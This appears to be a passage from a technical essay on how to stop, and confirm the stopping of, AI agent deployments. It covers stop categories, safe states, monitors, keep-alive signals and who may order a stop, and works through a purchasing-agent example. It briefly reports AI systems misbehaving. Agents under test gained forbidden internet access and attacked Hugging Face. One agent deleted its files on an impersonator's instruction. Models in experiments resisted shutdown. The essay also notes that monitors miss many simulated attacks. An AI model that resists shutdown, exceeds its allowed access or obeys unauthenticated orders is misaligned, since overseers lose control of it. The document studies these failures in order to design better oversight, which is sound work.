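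Zhu and Wang compared ways of preventing this in a small simulation that involved no outside companies. In each run, a worker had already scheduled an action when the stop began. When the controller only sent a cancellation, the worker acknowledged it, but the action still went through in both runs. Revoking the worker's authority at its source prevented new grants but didn't stop the scheduled action. The action failed only when the controller also placed a block at the receiving end. The simulation had too few runs to give a failure rate, but it shows how a scheduled action can survive a stop, and it supports measuring condition 1 where actions arrive. The 60 seconds of a category 0 stop should run until the last call has either gone through or been refused.

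The analogy with machinery allows for effects that persist after a stop. Stopping a press doesn't mend the part it has just crushed, and machinery standards don't require it to. But an AI agent's effects can set off more work. If the purchasing agent has emailed a supplier for a quote, the reply may arrive a day later, and if incoming mail opens a session, that reply is a pending trigger that another company controls. Condition 3 covers this trigger, so the operator has to disconnect the mailbox from the scaffold. Effects that can't restart the agent, such as a wrong entry in the accounts, don't prevent it from being off and belong on a separate list of repairs.

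The analogy is weakest for copies, because a conveyor has a fixed number of motors, while model weights, memory files and credentials are data that ordinary backups copy every night. Agents that learn from experience also pass on what they have stored. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, argues that a rollback has limited scope unless the caches, inherited model modifications and other agents that drew on the faulty material also pass their checks. Anyone who claims that an agent is off should likewise state what the claim covers, much as ISO 13850 lets an emergency stop button cover a predetermined section of a large installation.

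A motor also has no close counterpart to access rights that other companies administer. Blocking the network routes prevents the purchasing agent's own workers from using their access tokens, which stay valid for up to an hour after the operator revokes the credential. But if a session has passed its token to a program at another company, that program can keep making payments until the token expires. The finance department can prevent those payments by having the account frozen. Otherwise, the operator can't count condition 1 as met until the last token has expired, which may be nearly an hour after the 60-second limit.

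*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual kill switch under which revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. That would solve the token problem if every company receiving the credentials checked for revocation, which the payment company in the example doesn't do. Zhu and Wang conclude that a service can't count towards a finding that the agent has stopped if it offers no way to query or block an access right, or to confirm that it has expired, because nobody can show that such a service has stopped honouring the agent's authority.

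An operator can also revoke too much. Suppose the maintenance department has separately authorised one of the purchasing agent's sub-agents to order spare parts. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking agents' authority across organisations, warns that cancelling everything below a revoked agent can wrongly cut off a shared agent like this one, while a cancellation limited to one organisation's systems can miss descendants elsewhere. VERA would let the shared agent continue because its authorisation from maintenance is still valid. Under the five conditions, it may continue only if the operator first moves it out of the purchasing deployment and gives it its own credentials. Otherwise a component of that deployment is still executing, so the deployment isn't off.

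### Graduated interventions in the Singapore Consensus

Others have also concluded that an AI agent can be stopped to different degrees. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report's principle of interruptibility requires that operators be able to halt or redirect an agent whenever they need to, and to undo what it has done, using controls the agent can't interfere with. Developers should offer interventions ranging from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination, and deployers should choose among them according to how serious the problem is.

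Throttling, which means slowing the agent down, meets none of the five conditions because the agent keeps acting, even if it makes only one payment an hour. Pausing corresponds to category 2 only when it holds back every action and is monitored.

Isolation removes most of a system's power to act but can leave computation running. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its most serious level of hacking ability. According to Perez, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and continued development in isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access. This was a sensible precaution, but it did not turn the model off, and OpenAI accurately described it as pausing "internal activities involving Astra".

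Full termination comes closest to category 0, but ending an agent's program does not by itself cancel its schedules or revoke its credentials. The companion report leaves retiring agents to future work, and lists revoking credentials and ending sub-agents and background tasks among the topics to study. The five conditions already require those steps for any stop that counts as off, including one that lasts only an afternoon.

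The Singapore interventions are also ranked by severity, whereas stop categories describe what happens to the work and the power. A serious incident may therefore still call for category 1 if abandoning tasks halfway would do more harm than finishing them. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing an agent's permissions where full termination would cause large losses. Narrowing permissions or redirecting an agent lets it continue under tighter limits, so neither belongs to a stop category. Reversing an agent's past actions is a repair that an operator can begin after any of the three stops.

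The kill switches TechTarget describes fit the categories better. A hard stop cuts connections, ends running programs and revokes keys, much like category 0. A session quarantine, or soft pause, suspends one problematic task or queue without crashing the agent, so it is a partial category 2 stop without the monitor that category 2 requires. TechTarget lists no timed wind-down like category 1, although it recommends rolling back half-finished transactions where possible.

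### Whether "off" should stay a yes or no

Under this proposal, a deployment is off if and only if it meets all five conditions. Categories 0 and 1 are two ways of reaching that state. Category 2 is a hold, and a status page should label it as one. Treating "off" as a matter of degree would let a company present a category 2 hold as a form of off, and it would not give a clear answer to a finance manager who asks whether the agent can still spend money.

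Perez criticises the kill-switch vocabulary for treating stopping as "a single decisive act" that takes a machine from running to not running. His criticism applies to the process of stopping, which for an agent involves several steps and often several companies. It doesn't rule out a yes-or-no test of whether the agent has stopped.

The operator may still be unable to tell whether the system is off. Zhu and Wang's procedure has three possible verdicts, which amount to stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. It returns an indeterminate verdict when evidence is missing or contradictory, and never changes that verdict to a success because time has run out. The deployment either meets the conditions or doesn't, but the operator doesn't know which. Suppose that after 60 seconds the purchasing agent's operator has confirmed the stop in both main regions but can't reach the standby region. The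 operator should tell the finance manager that nobody knows yet whether the agent is off, and until someone does, the company should act as though the agent can still spend money.

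## Choosing a safe state and a stop category

The five conditions for "off" describe the deployment but not whatever depended on it. An assistant that ranks emergency patients could meet all five within a minute and leave nobody in the waiting room deciding who needs a doctor first. A stop therefore has to end in a safe state, and the right stop category is the one that reaches that state with the least harm.

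### Why a chemical plant shuts down in sequence

Perez explains that abruptly halting a chemical plant can release all at once the heat, pressure and reactive material it normally keeps under control, causing a runaway reaction, a burst of pressure or a toxic release. Suppose two chemicals give off heat as they combine in a reactor, and a pump circulates cooling water around it. If an operator cuts all the power, the pump stops, but the chemicals already inside keep reacting and the temperature climbs. A safer shutdown closes the feed first and stops the pump only after the reaction has died down.

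IEC 61511-1, the standard for safety systems in the process industry, defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", according to Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state?* This definition is close to circular, and applying it depends on the process. Some safe states exist only while the process keeps running, and some processes have to pass through several states before they reach the final safe state.

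These transitions are risky even with a written procedure. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018) reports that the US Chemical Safety Board cites a 2010 study of refineries in which half of all process safety incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The figure doesn't separate shutdowns from startups, but half is a large share for infrequent events.

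Plants therefore automate the shutdown. When a reading crosses a threshold, a controller moves the valves in a set order. Engineers usually design the equipment so that losing power or signal also puts the plant in its safe state. For example, a spring closes the feed valve unless an electric current holds it open. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice, though the standard doesn't require it. This design helped in 2017 at a Saudi petrochemical plant, where attackers had planted malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers. The malware accidentally made the controllers fail, which shut the plant down, and investigators then found the malware.

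*Faramesh* (2026), a design for software that permits or refuses each of an agent's actions, applies the same principle. If a fault prevents the software from producing a valid record of its decision, it denies the action. This works well for payments, because a payment that doesn't go out today can usually go out tomorrow. Denying the action would be dangerous for an agent that runs the cooling pump, where doing nothing causes the harm.

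A safe state also has to last after the stop switches equipment off. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Its hand brakes could not hold it alone, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

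### A stopped car in a live lane

Transport rules often let a vehicle reach a better place before it stops. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". Perez explains that on current British trains, an alarm pulled between stations doesn't apply the brakes, and the driver may carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely.

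In automated driving, the safe state is called a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may reach it by stopping in its current path, leaving the active lanes or returning to a depot. The best choice depends on the place and the fault. In an example from BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt immediately.

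On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but some passengers were still unsafe after their taxis stopped. The Republic reported that some were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

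Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic signals. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections. According to Waymo's account in Smart Cities Dive, the cars' software can ask staff to confirm a decision, and the number of requests overwhelmed the company. Waymo then directed the fleet to pull over and park so it could return the cars to its depots in waves. A whole fleet waiting at intersections can block traffic across a city, even though one car doing so is only a nuisance, so a safe state for a deployment with many replicas has to remain safe when all of them stop together.

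An article published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticizes J3016 for letting the minimal risk condition vary with the driving system's own failures. If the condition is whatever state a system can still reach, every system reaches it. The article proposes separating the attainable condition, which is the best state a vehicle can reach with its faults, from the expected condition, which depends only on the road and the vehicle apart from its driving system. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may only be able to stop in its lane, but the driving system has failed because the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder.

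An AI operator can use the same distinction by writing down the expected safe state before looking at what the software can do. Suppose the purchasing agent's scaffold has no way to cancel a half-placed order. The safe state should still require someone to complete or cancel that order, so the operator should either add the missing function or give the job to staff.

Moving to a safer place before stopping can also cause harm. In October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the taxi's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car out of traffic. The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times article *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged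 a pedestrian* (2023). Staying still would have been safer. A controlled stop often relies on the system's own assessment of what has happened, and that assessment may be what has failed.

### Safe states for three AI deployments

The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk AI system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state. Technical work can also take the safe state for granted. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) gives its agents a HALT action and explicitly assumes that this action leads to safety from any state that isn't already unsafe. Someone still has to make that assumption true for each real deployment.

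The table proposes safe states for the purchasing agent, a hospital assistant that reads arriving patients' symptoms and suggests who should see a doctor first, and a service robot. The robot, described in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026), visits residents' rooms, checks on their wellbeing and brings water.

| Deployment | Safe state | What must continue without AI |
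|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | It can start no payment, and every order is complete, cancelled or on a list for staff | Urgent payments, and orders for parts that the factory can't do without |
| Hospital triage assistant | It issues no rankings, and nurses have a readable list of everyone waiting, with the old rankings marked as out of date | Assessment of every patient, including those already ranked |
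| Care robot | It is still, presses on nobody, blocks no doorway and can't start moving | Visits to the residents, and the robot's brakes |

The payment agent can safely do nothing for a while, since most suppliers can wait a day for their money. Someone still has to deal with the half-finished orders, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. For the purchasing agent, that is the manufacturer.

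A triage assistant that goes silent is more dangerous, because patients keep arriving and their conditions change. A nurse may also go on trusting a list that has stopped updating. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for running agents in which the software records any reduced mode of operation and keeps people from mistaking it for normal service. The hospital also needs enough trained nurses to take over. If 40 patients are waiting and each assessment takes three minutes, one nurse needs two hours to see them all, while four nurses need half an hour. A hospital that has cut its triage staff because the assistant works well may no longer be able to reach its safe state.

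Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service while an AI system is interrupted. For example, a hospital would still have to triage patients, a bank to authorise payments and a water utility to maintain supply. He finds no such duty in existing law.

With the robot, the operator can stop the AI and the machine in different ways. In the design by Bensalem and colleagues, a separate layer limits the robot's speed and force and can bring it to a safe stop. The operator can therefore cut off the language model at once, as in category 0, while the robot's own controller withdraws the arm, moves the robot clear of the doorway and then cuts power to the motors, as in category 1. Perez would also require physical equipment to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password or training. Staff then have to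 make the remaining visits, because residents may still need water.

Some equipment has to keep running during a stop. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't immediately restore the plants' capacity, which takes days to return. The safe state here keeps water flowing, with the pumps running on fixed settings that need no AI.

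### When a controlled stop is better than an abrupt cut

A category 1 stop lets the deployment keep acting for a few minutes, and a category 0 stop leaves work half done. The following rule for choosing between them is a proposal. Let *r* be the expected harm per minute while the deployment is stopping, *T* the length of the controlled stop in minutes, and *H* the expected harm of an abrupt cut. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. Prefer category 1 when

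*rT* < *H*.

The rule assumes that the operator can measure both harms in the same unit, such as dollars. It treats *r* as constant, so if the harm falls as sessions close, the operator should add it up minute by minute. It also assumes that the controlled stop finishes all the open work. If some sessions would still be incomplete, the harm they cause belongs on the left side of the inequality. Both kinds of stop share the same final category 0 steps and any delay before the stop begins, so these don't change the comparison. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $600,000 as equal to a certain loss of $6,000, which a small company may not accept.

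Suppose an abrupt cut would leave 5% of the purchasing agent's 60 sessions, or three sessions, half finished. If each costs $2,000 to sort out, for instance because a supplier ships an order that nobody recorded, *H* is $6,000.

A controlled stop of five minutes allows ten more payments at the agent's usual rate, worth $9,000 in total. Only payments to the wrong suppliers cause harm, so *rT* is the value of those payments. Category 1 is better if a third of the total goes to the wrong suppliers, because *rT* is then $3,000, but category 0 is better if all of it does and *rT* is $9,000. The two categories are equal when *rT* is $6,000, or two thirds of the total.

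The break-even point depends heavily on the inputs, as the table shows. Each row changes one thing in the example.

| Change | Most that wrong payments could cost | *H* | Category 1 is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9,000 | $6,000 | Less than 67% of the value is wrongly paid |
| The stop takes the full 15 minutes allowed | $27,000 | $6,000 | Less than 22% is wrongly paid |
| The faulty agent pays three times as fast | $27,000 | $6,000 | Less than 22% is wrongly paid |
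| The company recovers half of any wrong payment | $4,500 | $6,000 | Always |
| The cut leaves 10% of sessions half finished | $9,000 | $12,000 | Always |

The operator can also use the rule to set the wind-down timer, since a controlled stop is worth continuing for at most *H*/*r* minutes. If half the value is being misdirected, *r* is $900 a minute and the limit is 6 minutes 40 seconds.

A controlled stop does much less harm if wrong payments can be recovered. Perez suggests that the law could require a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effect, such as holding a transfer before it settles. If the payment company held every transfer for an hour, the manufacturer could let its sessions finish and then cancel the wrong payments.

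The designer should do all of this, as the designer of a machine's emergency stop does. An employee who has just noticed strange payments shouldn't have to estimate *r*. The operator should choose the default category in advance and give the employee a few simple reasons to override it.

### When to cut at once

One reason to override the rule is that nobody knows what caused the fault. An estimate of *r* comes from the agent's past behaviour, which may be a poor guide to what a malfunctioning agent will do next. The agent that has been paying the wrong suppliers might start deleting invoices. Cruise's taxi misread the situation and made things worse by carrying out a planned manoeuvre, and an agent with an unknown fault could do the same while winding down.

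Suspected hostile use is another reason to choose a category 0 stop, which gives an attacker less time and depends on fewer parts of the deployment. An attacker who controls the agent also controls *r*, and can use the remaining minutes of a wind-down to send the largest payments the account allows. The attacker may also have tampered with the programs that manage the wind-down, as the Triton attackers did with the safety controllers.

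The rule also fails when the harm cannot be undone. It treats a small chance of a terrible outcome as equivalent to a modest financial loss, but a company can't pay to make a design confidential again once an agent has published it. If such harm could happen during the wind-down, the operator should stop the system immediately instead.

However, the abrupt cut may cause the irreversible harm, as it could if the agent were controlling the chemical reactor. In that case, the operator should immediately remove the agent's power to act and let equipment that doesn't depend on the AI shut the process down in sequence. If no such equipment exists, a category 0 stop can't reach a safe state, and the agent shouldn't be controlling the reactor.

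### When a hold is enough

A category 2 stop suits a short interruption whose cause is known and lies outside the deployment. Suppose a supplier's catalogue shows the wrong prices and the supplier expects to correct them within an hour. Nobody suspects the purchasing agent, its credentials or the monitor, so the operator can put the agent on hold.

The hold postpones the harm of an abrupt cut but doesn't remove it. If the monitor detects activity and triggers category 0, cutting off the three half-finished sessions still costs $6,000. At a 10% chance, the expected cost is $600, plus whatever the delay costs. This compares well with winding down and restarting the whole deployment for the sake of an hour.

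Category 2 isn't enough when people need protection from the agent while they work. Finance staff repairing the accounts database are like technicians inside a machine, so they need category 0 or 1 followed by lockout. A hold also doesn't replace the minimum service, because nurses have to take over triage whether the assistant is on hold or off.

The longer a hold lasts, the more likely something is to trip the monitor, and the more of the saved work goes out of date. A supplier's quote may expire, or an employee may buy the bearings elsewhere. The operator should set an expiry time at the start, after which the agent must either resume or go through a category 1 stop.

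## Deciding to stop: triggers, authority and delay

A faulty agent keeps acting until someone or something orders it to stop. Until then, the purchasing agent pays out $1,800 a minute at its usual rate. The order can come from a person, an automatic monitor, or the loss of a keep-alive signal, which is a message that must keep arriving for the system to keep running. Each trigger can lead to a false stop, which halts a system that was working properly, or a missed stop, which leaves a faulty one running.

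### A person at the button

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

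The button required no password, training or permission. After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign worked, but reminding riders costs little.

Trained people also fail to stop when they should. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches they are required to abandon. At a DuPont chemical plant in 2014, control room staff attributed several alarms to a long-standing problem, and a gas release killed four workers.

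A faulty payment is harder to recognise than a trapped rider. A finance clerk who sees a $40,000 order for bearings may assume somebody approved it. If the clerk does stop the agent, they may learn that the factory wanted a year's supply.

### An automatic monitor

A monitor is a program that watches the deployment and orders a stop when it detects a problem. It can check every payment at any hour, but it may miss a fault that its designers did not anticipate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic's monitoring was tested ten times against 40 simulated attacks. Twenty of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught in all ten. A monitor may do better against faults that aren't designed to evade it. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95% of an agent's violations, on average nearly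 four steps before they happened.

False stops become a problem when a monitor makes many checks. The purchasing agent makes 2,880 payments a day. If the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will trigger about three false stops a day, and each abrupt cut costs $6,000 in half-finished sessions.

The operator could require two monitors to agree before stopping the agent. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only one payment in a million, or about one a year. But if each monitor catches 90% of real faults, both will catch only 81% of them.

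### A signal that has to keep arriving

A button or a monitor has to send a signal to cause a stop, whereas a keep-alive arrangement causes one when no signal arrives. Perez found an early version of the keep-alive arrangement in an 1898 London railway rule book. A small explosive charge on the rail warned a driver to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no other signal followed the bang, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

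For the purchasing agent, a controller outside the deployment could send a message every 20 seconds to a gate on the agent's network routes. If 60 seconds passed without a valid message, the gate would close and start a category 0 stop. The stop would still happen if the controller crashed or someone cut its cable.

However, the messages show only that the controller is running. They could arrive on time all day while the agent paid the wrong suppliers. To prevent this, the controller should send each message only after a monitor has checked the latest payments. The agent must also be unable to produce the messages itself.

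Ordinary network trouble causes false stops. Any interruption longer than a minute would halt a healthy agent, and a fault in a shared network could halt every deployment that relied on it. Waiting five minutes instead of one would prevent many of these stops but allow up to $9,000 in payments after contact was lost.

### A time budget for the stop

Machines can't stop instantly, so their builders place sensors far enough from the danger to allow for the delay. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards around machinery, calculates the minimum distance by multiplying the total stopping time by a person's approach speed, then adding an allowance for how far someone can reach before the sensor responds. The total stopping time includes the time the sensor and controls take to react and the time the machine takes to stop moving. If the total is half a second, someone walking at 1.6 metres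 per second covers 0.8 metres before the machine stops, so the sensor must be at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus the allowance.

The same calculation, applied here by analogy, gives the amount of money that leaves before a stop takes full effect:

*L* = *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄)

Here *L* is the total amount paid, whether correctly or not, and *v* is the amount paid per minute. The four times are the time taken to detect the fault, the time taken to decide to stop, the time taken to carry out the stop, and any remaining time in which access still works. Detection time starts when the fault begins, which may be long before the first alert.

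Suppose a monitor takes 10 minutes to detect that the purchasing agent is paying the wrong suppliers, and staff take 30 minutes to decide what to do. Carrying out the decision takes another 2 minutes, one for the order to reach the controls and one for the category 0 stop. Blocking the network routes leaves the agent with no access, but if the operator only revokes the payment credential, existing access tokens may work for another 60 minutes.

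| How the stop happens | Detection | Decision | Execution | Remaining access | Total minutes | Payments let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide, routes blocked | 10 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 42 | $75,600 |
| Authorised in advance, routes blocked | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 | $21,600 |
| Staff decide, credential revoked only | 10 | 30 | 2 | Up to 60 | Up to 102 | Up to $183,600 |
| Authorised in advance, credential revoked only | 10 | 0 | 2 | Up to 60 | Up to 72 | Up to $129,600 |

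When staff decide whether to stop the system, that decision causes the longest delay, provided the operator blocks the routes. A faster kill command would save at most two minutes, or $3,600. A category 1 stop would also add up to 15 minutes for its wind-down.

The company can also start from the largest loss it could bear. If that is $10,000, the whole stop can take no more than about five and a half minutes, so even the 12-minute version is too slow. The company could then limit how fast the agent pays out money, much as a railway sets a speed limit to suit its brakes. With a cap of $833 a minute, the agent would pay out just under $10,000 during a 12-minute stop. Holding each payment for longer than the stop takes would be the closest equivalent of a safety distance.

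### Authorising the stop in advance

During the 30-minute decision, someone has to read the alert, check whether it is real and perhaps find a manager who can approve the stop. The company can avoid this delay by deciding beforehand which signals justify a stop and letting the monitor or the person on duty act on them at once.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the alerts are real. If an alert is real, waiting 30 minutes lets through another $54,000, all of it lost in the worst case. If the alert is false, an immediate stop wastes $6,000. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real. Stopping first is cheaper when

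*p* × $54,000 > (1 − *p*) × $6,000,

which is true whenever *p* is above 10%. If only a third of the payments go to the wrong suppliers, the threshold rises to 25%.

The single monitor described earlier meets neither threshold. If the agent develops one real fault a month, the monitor produces about 86 false alerts for each real one, so *p* is roughly 1%. If two independent monitors must agree, about nine in ten alerts are real. The company could safely let the monitors stop the agent when they agree, and send alerts from only one monitor to a person.

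As a smaller step, the company can authorise in advance a block on the route to the payment company, triggered by a single alert, while staff investigate. This wouldn't count as a stop in any category, but staff could take their 30 minutes without the company losing $1,800 a minute.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's detailed chronology of the attack shows that the company had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

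Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unofficial message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. The activity continued until it made a shared service unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI took that service offline the next day and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the significance of the messages between agents.

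The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it, removed the attacker from its systems and revoked the affected credentials. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

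Hugging Face had ended the break-in without stopping the agents' evaluation, which was still running at OpenAI on 19 July. At 12:03 UTC that day, OpenAI received another alert about unusual activity. Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. They found evidence linking their agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but they found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

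The amount of activity to watch may have been part of the difficulty. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026). OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

OpenAI then changed what staff are expected to do when they are unsure. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need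 to stop it, which would no longer be enough for an alert of this kind.

The rule would have helped on 19 July if the 12:03 alert had paged staff immediately, because they would have had to rule it out or pause the runs by 12:33. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it made that estimate in hindsight, and the monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the models themselves use.

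An hour is still a long time for a fast-moving system. If the alert and the decision each took 30 minutes, the purchasing agent would pay out $108,000 before the stop began. The 30-minute alert target also excludes any time before monitoring detects the activity. OpenAI is working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not respond. A missing response would then trigger the stop, as a missing keep-alive signal does. In September, OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

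### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to examine how often AI systems are stopped. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400, and he excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. He did not count withdrawing a product after the harm was complete as a stop.

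In 340 of those 972 incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it, as in the escalator case. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. Only 32 of the 241 stops that happened were built-in technical stops. The rest came from companies, government agencies, courts, and platform or cloud providers.

| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Share lacking the technology, where a stop was possible but absent |
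|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 883 | 18% | 13% |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 42% |
| Agent | 120 | 32% | 86% |

People stopped agents more often than other systems, though Perez can't tell whether people were more cautious with agents or agents were more dangerous. Where agents lacked a stop, the missing part was usually technical. Only 6 of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots, so the figures are weak evidence about systems like the purchasing agent.

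The 80% figure may overstate the share of missed stops, because a stop that quietly prevents harm may never reach the database. The incidents were also hard to classify. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules he had set in advance. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. He also counted deepfakes and similar content as lacking legal authority, which lowers the technical share for systems that aren't agents.

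### Who may give the order

A stop can also go wrong because the wrong person orders it. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges on a stranger's instructions. The stranger had only changed a display name to match the owner's, and the agent had identified its owner from that name and the tone of the conversation.

Authentication means checking that an order comes from the person it appears to come from, and authorisation means checking that this person may give it. The agent in this case did neither properly, and it treated the stop, the deletion and the transfer of privileges as a single request. A stop order should go to a controller outside the agent that can check the sender's login and has no power except to stop the system. Otherwise, a supplier's email saying "cancel all orders" might halt the purchasing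 agent.

These checks add to the time a stop takes. Suppose the controller telephones a manager to confirm each order, which takes 10 minutes. During a real fault, that delay could cost $18,000, as much as three false stops. The call is worth making only if it prevents more than three false stops for every real fault. A company login that employees already use takes seconds to check and records who gave the order.

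When many people can trigger a stop, some will probably misuse it. Perez reports that one British train operator recorded 219 deliberate misuses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

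Open access is the better choice for the purchasing agent. Any finance or purchasing employee should be able to stop it, because a false stop costs $6,000 and the company can see who ordered it. The company shouldn't punish an honest mistake, or the next clerk may wait for a manager. The controller should also confirm immediately that it has received the stop order. In 2013, London Underground passengers pulled an alarm in a smoky carriage, saw no response and climbed out onto the track.

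The hospital triage assistant needs tighter control over who can stop it, because a false stop suddenly leaves nurses to assess a full waiting room. California's rules for oil refineries are a useful model. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Similarly, any nurse could recommend stopping the assistant, and the nurse in charge of the shift could order the stop without asking anyone else.

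## Carrying out the stop: access, queues, schedules and replicas

A stop order has no effect until a person or a program carries it out on every part in the inventory. Some parts restart others, so the order of the steps matters. The following order is a proposal for a category 0 stop:

1. Remove the power to act, by blocking the network routes to the tools and revoking the credentials.
2. Refuse new work from the queue, employees and incoming mail.
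3. Disable the pending triggers.
4. End the running processes.
5. Isolate anything that doesn't respond.

Access comes first because the agent needs it to do harm. Suppose an operator carries out the five steps on the purchasing agent by hand, at three minutes a step. In this order, payments end after 3 minutes and $5,400. If the operator leaves access until last, payments can continue for 15 minutes and reach $27,000, because the supervisor replaces any workers the operator kills in the meantime. Triggers come before processes because any trigger left in place could start new workers to replace the killed ones.

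A program can do all this much faster. It should send the commands a few seconds apart, without waiting for each to finish, and continue if one fails.

A category 1 stop begins with steps 2 and 3 and leaves the other three until the wind-down ends. If the agent runs physical equipment, independent controls must take over that equipment before step 1.

None of the steps involves telling the model to stop. Perez reports that in shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that rank above a user's message. Operators therefore can't rely on a firmer instruction in place of a block.

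The operator's commands also travel over a network, so if step 1 closes every route into a region, the operator can no longer end the programs there. The stop needs a separate management route that the agent's credentials can't open.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent orders to stock exchanges. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

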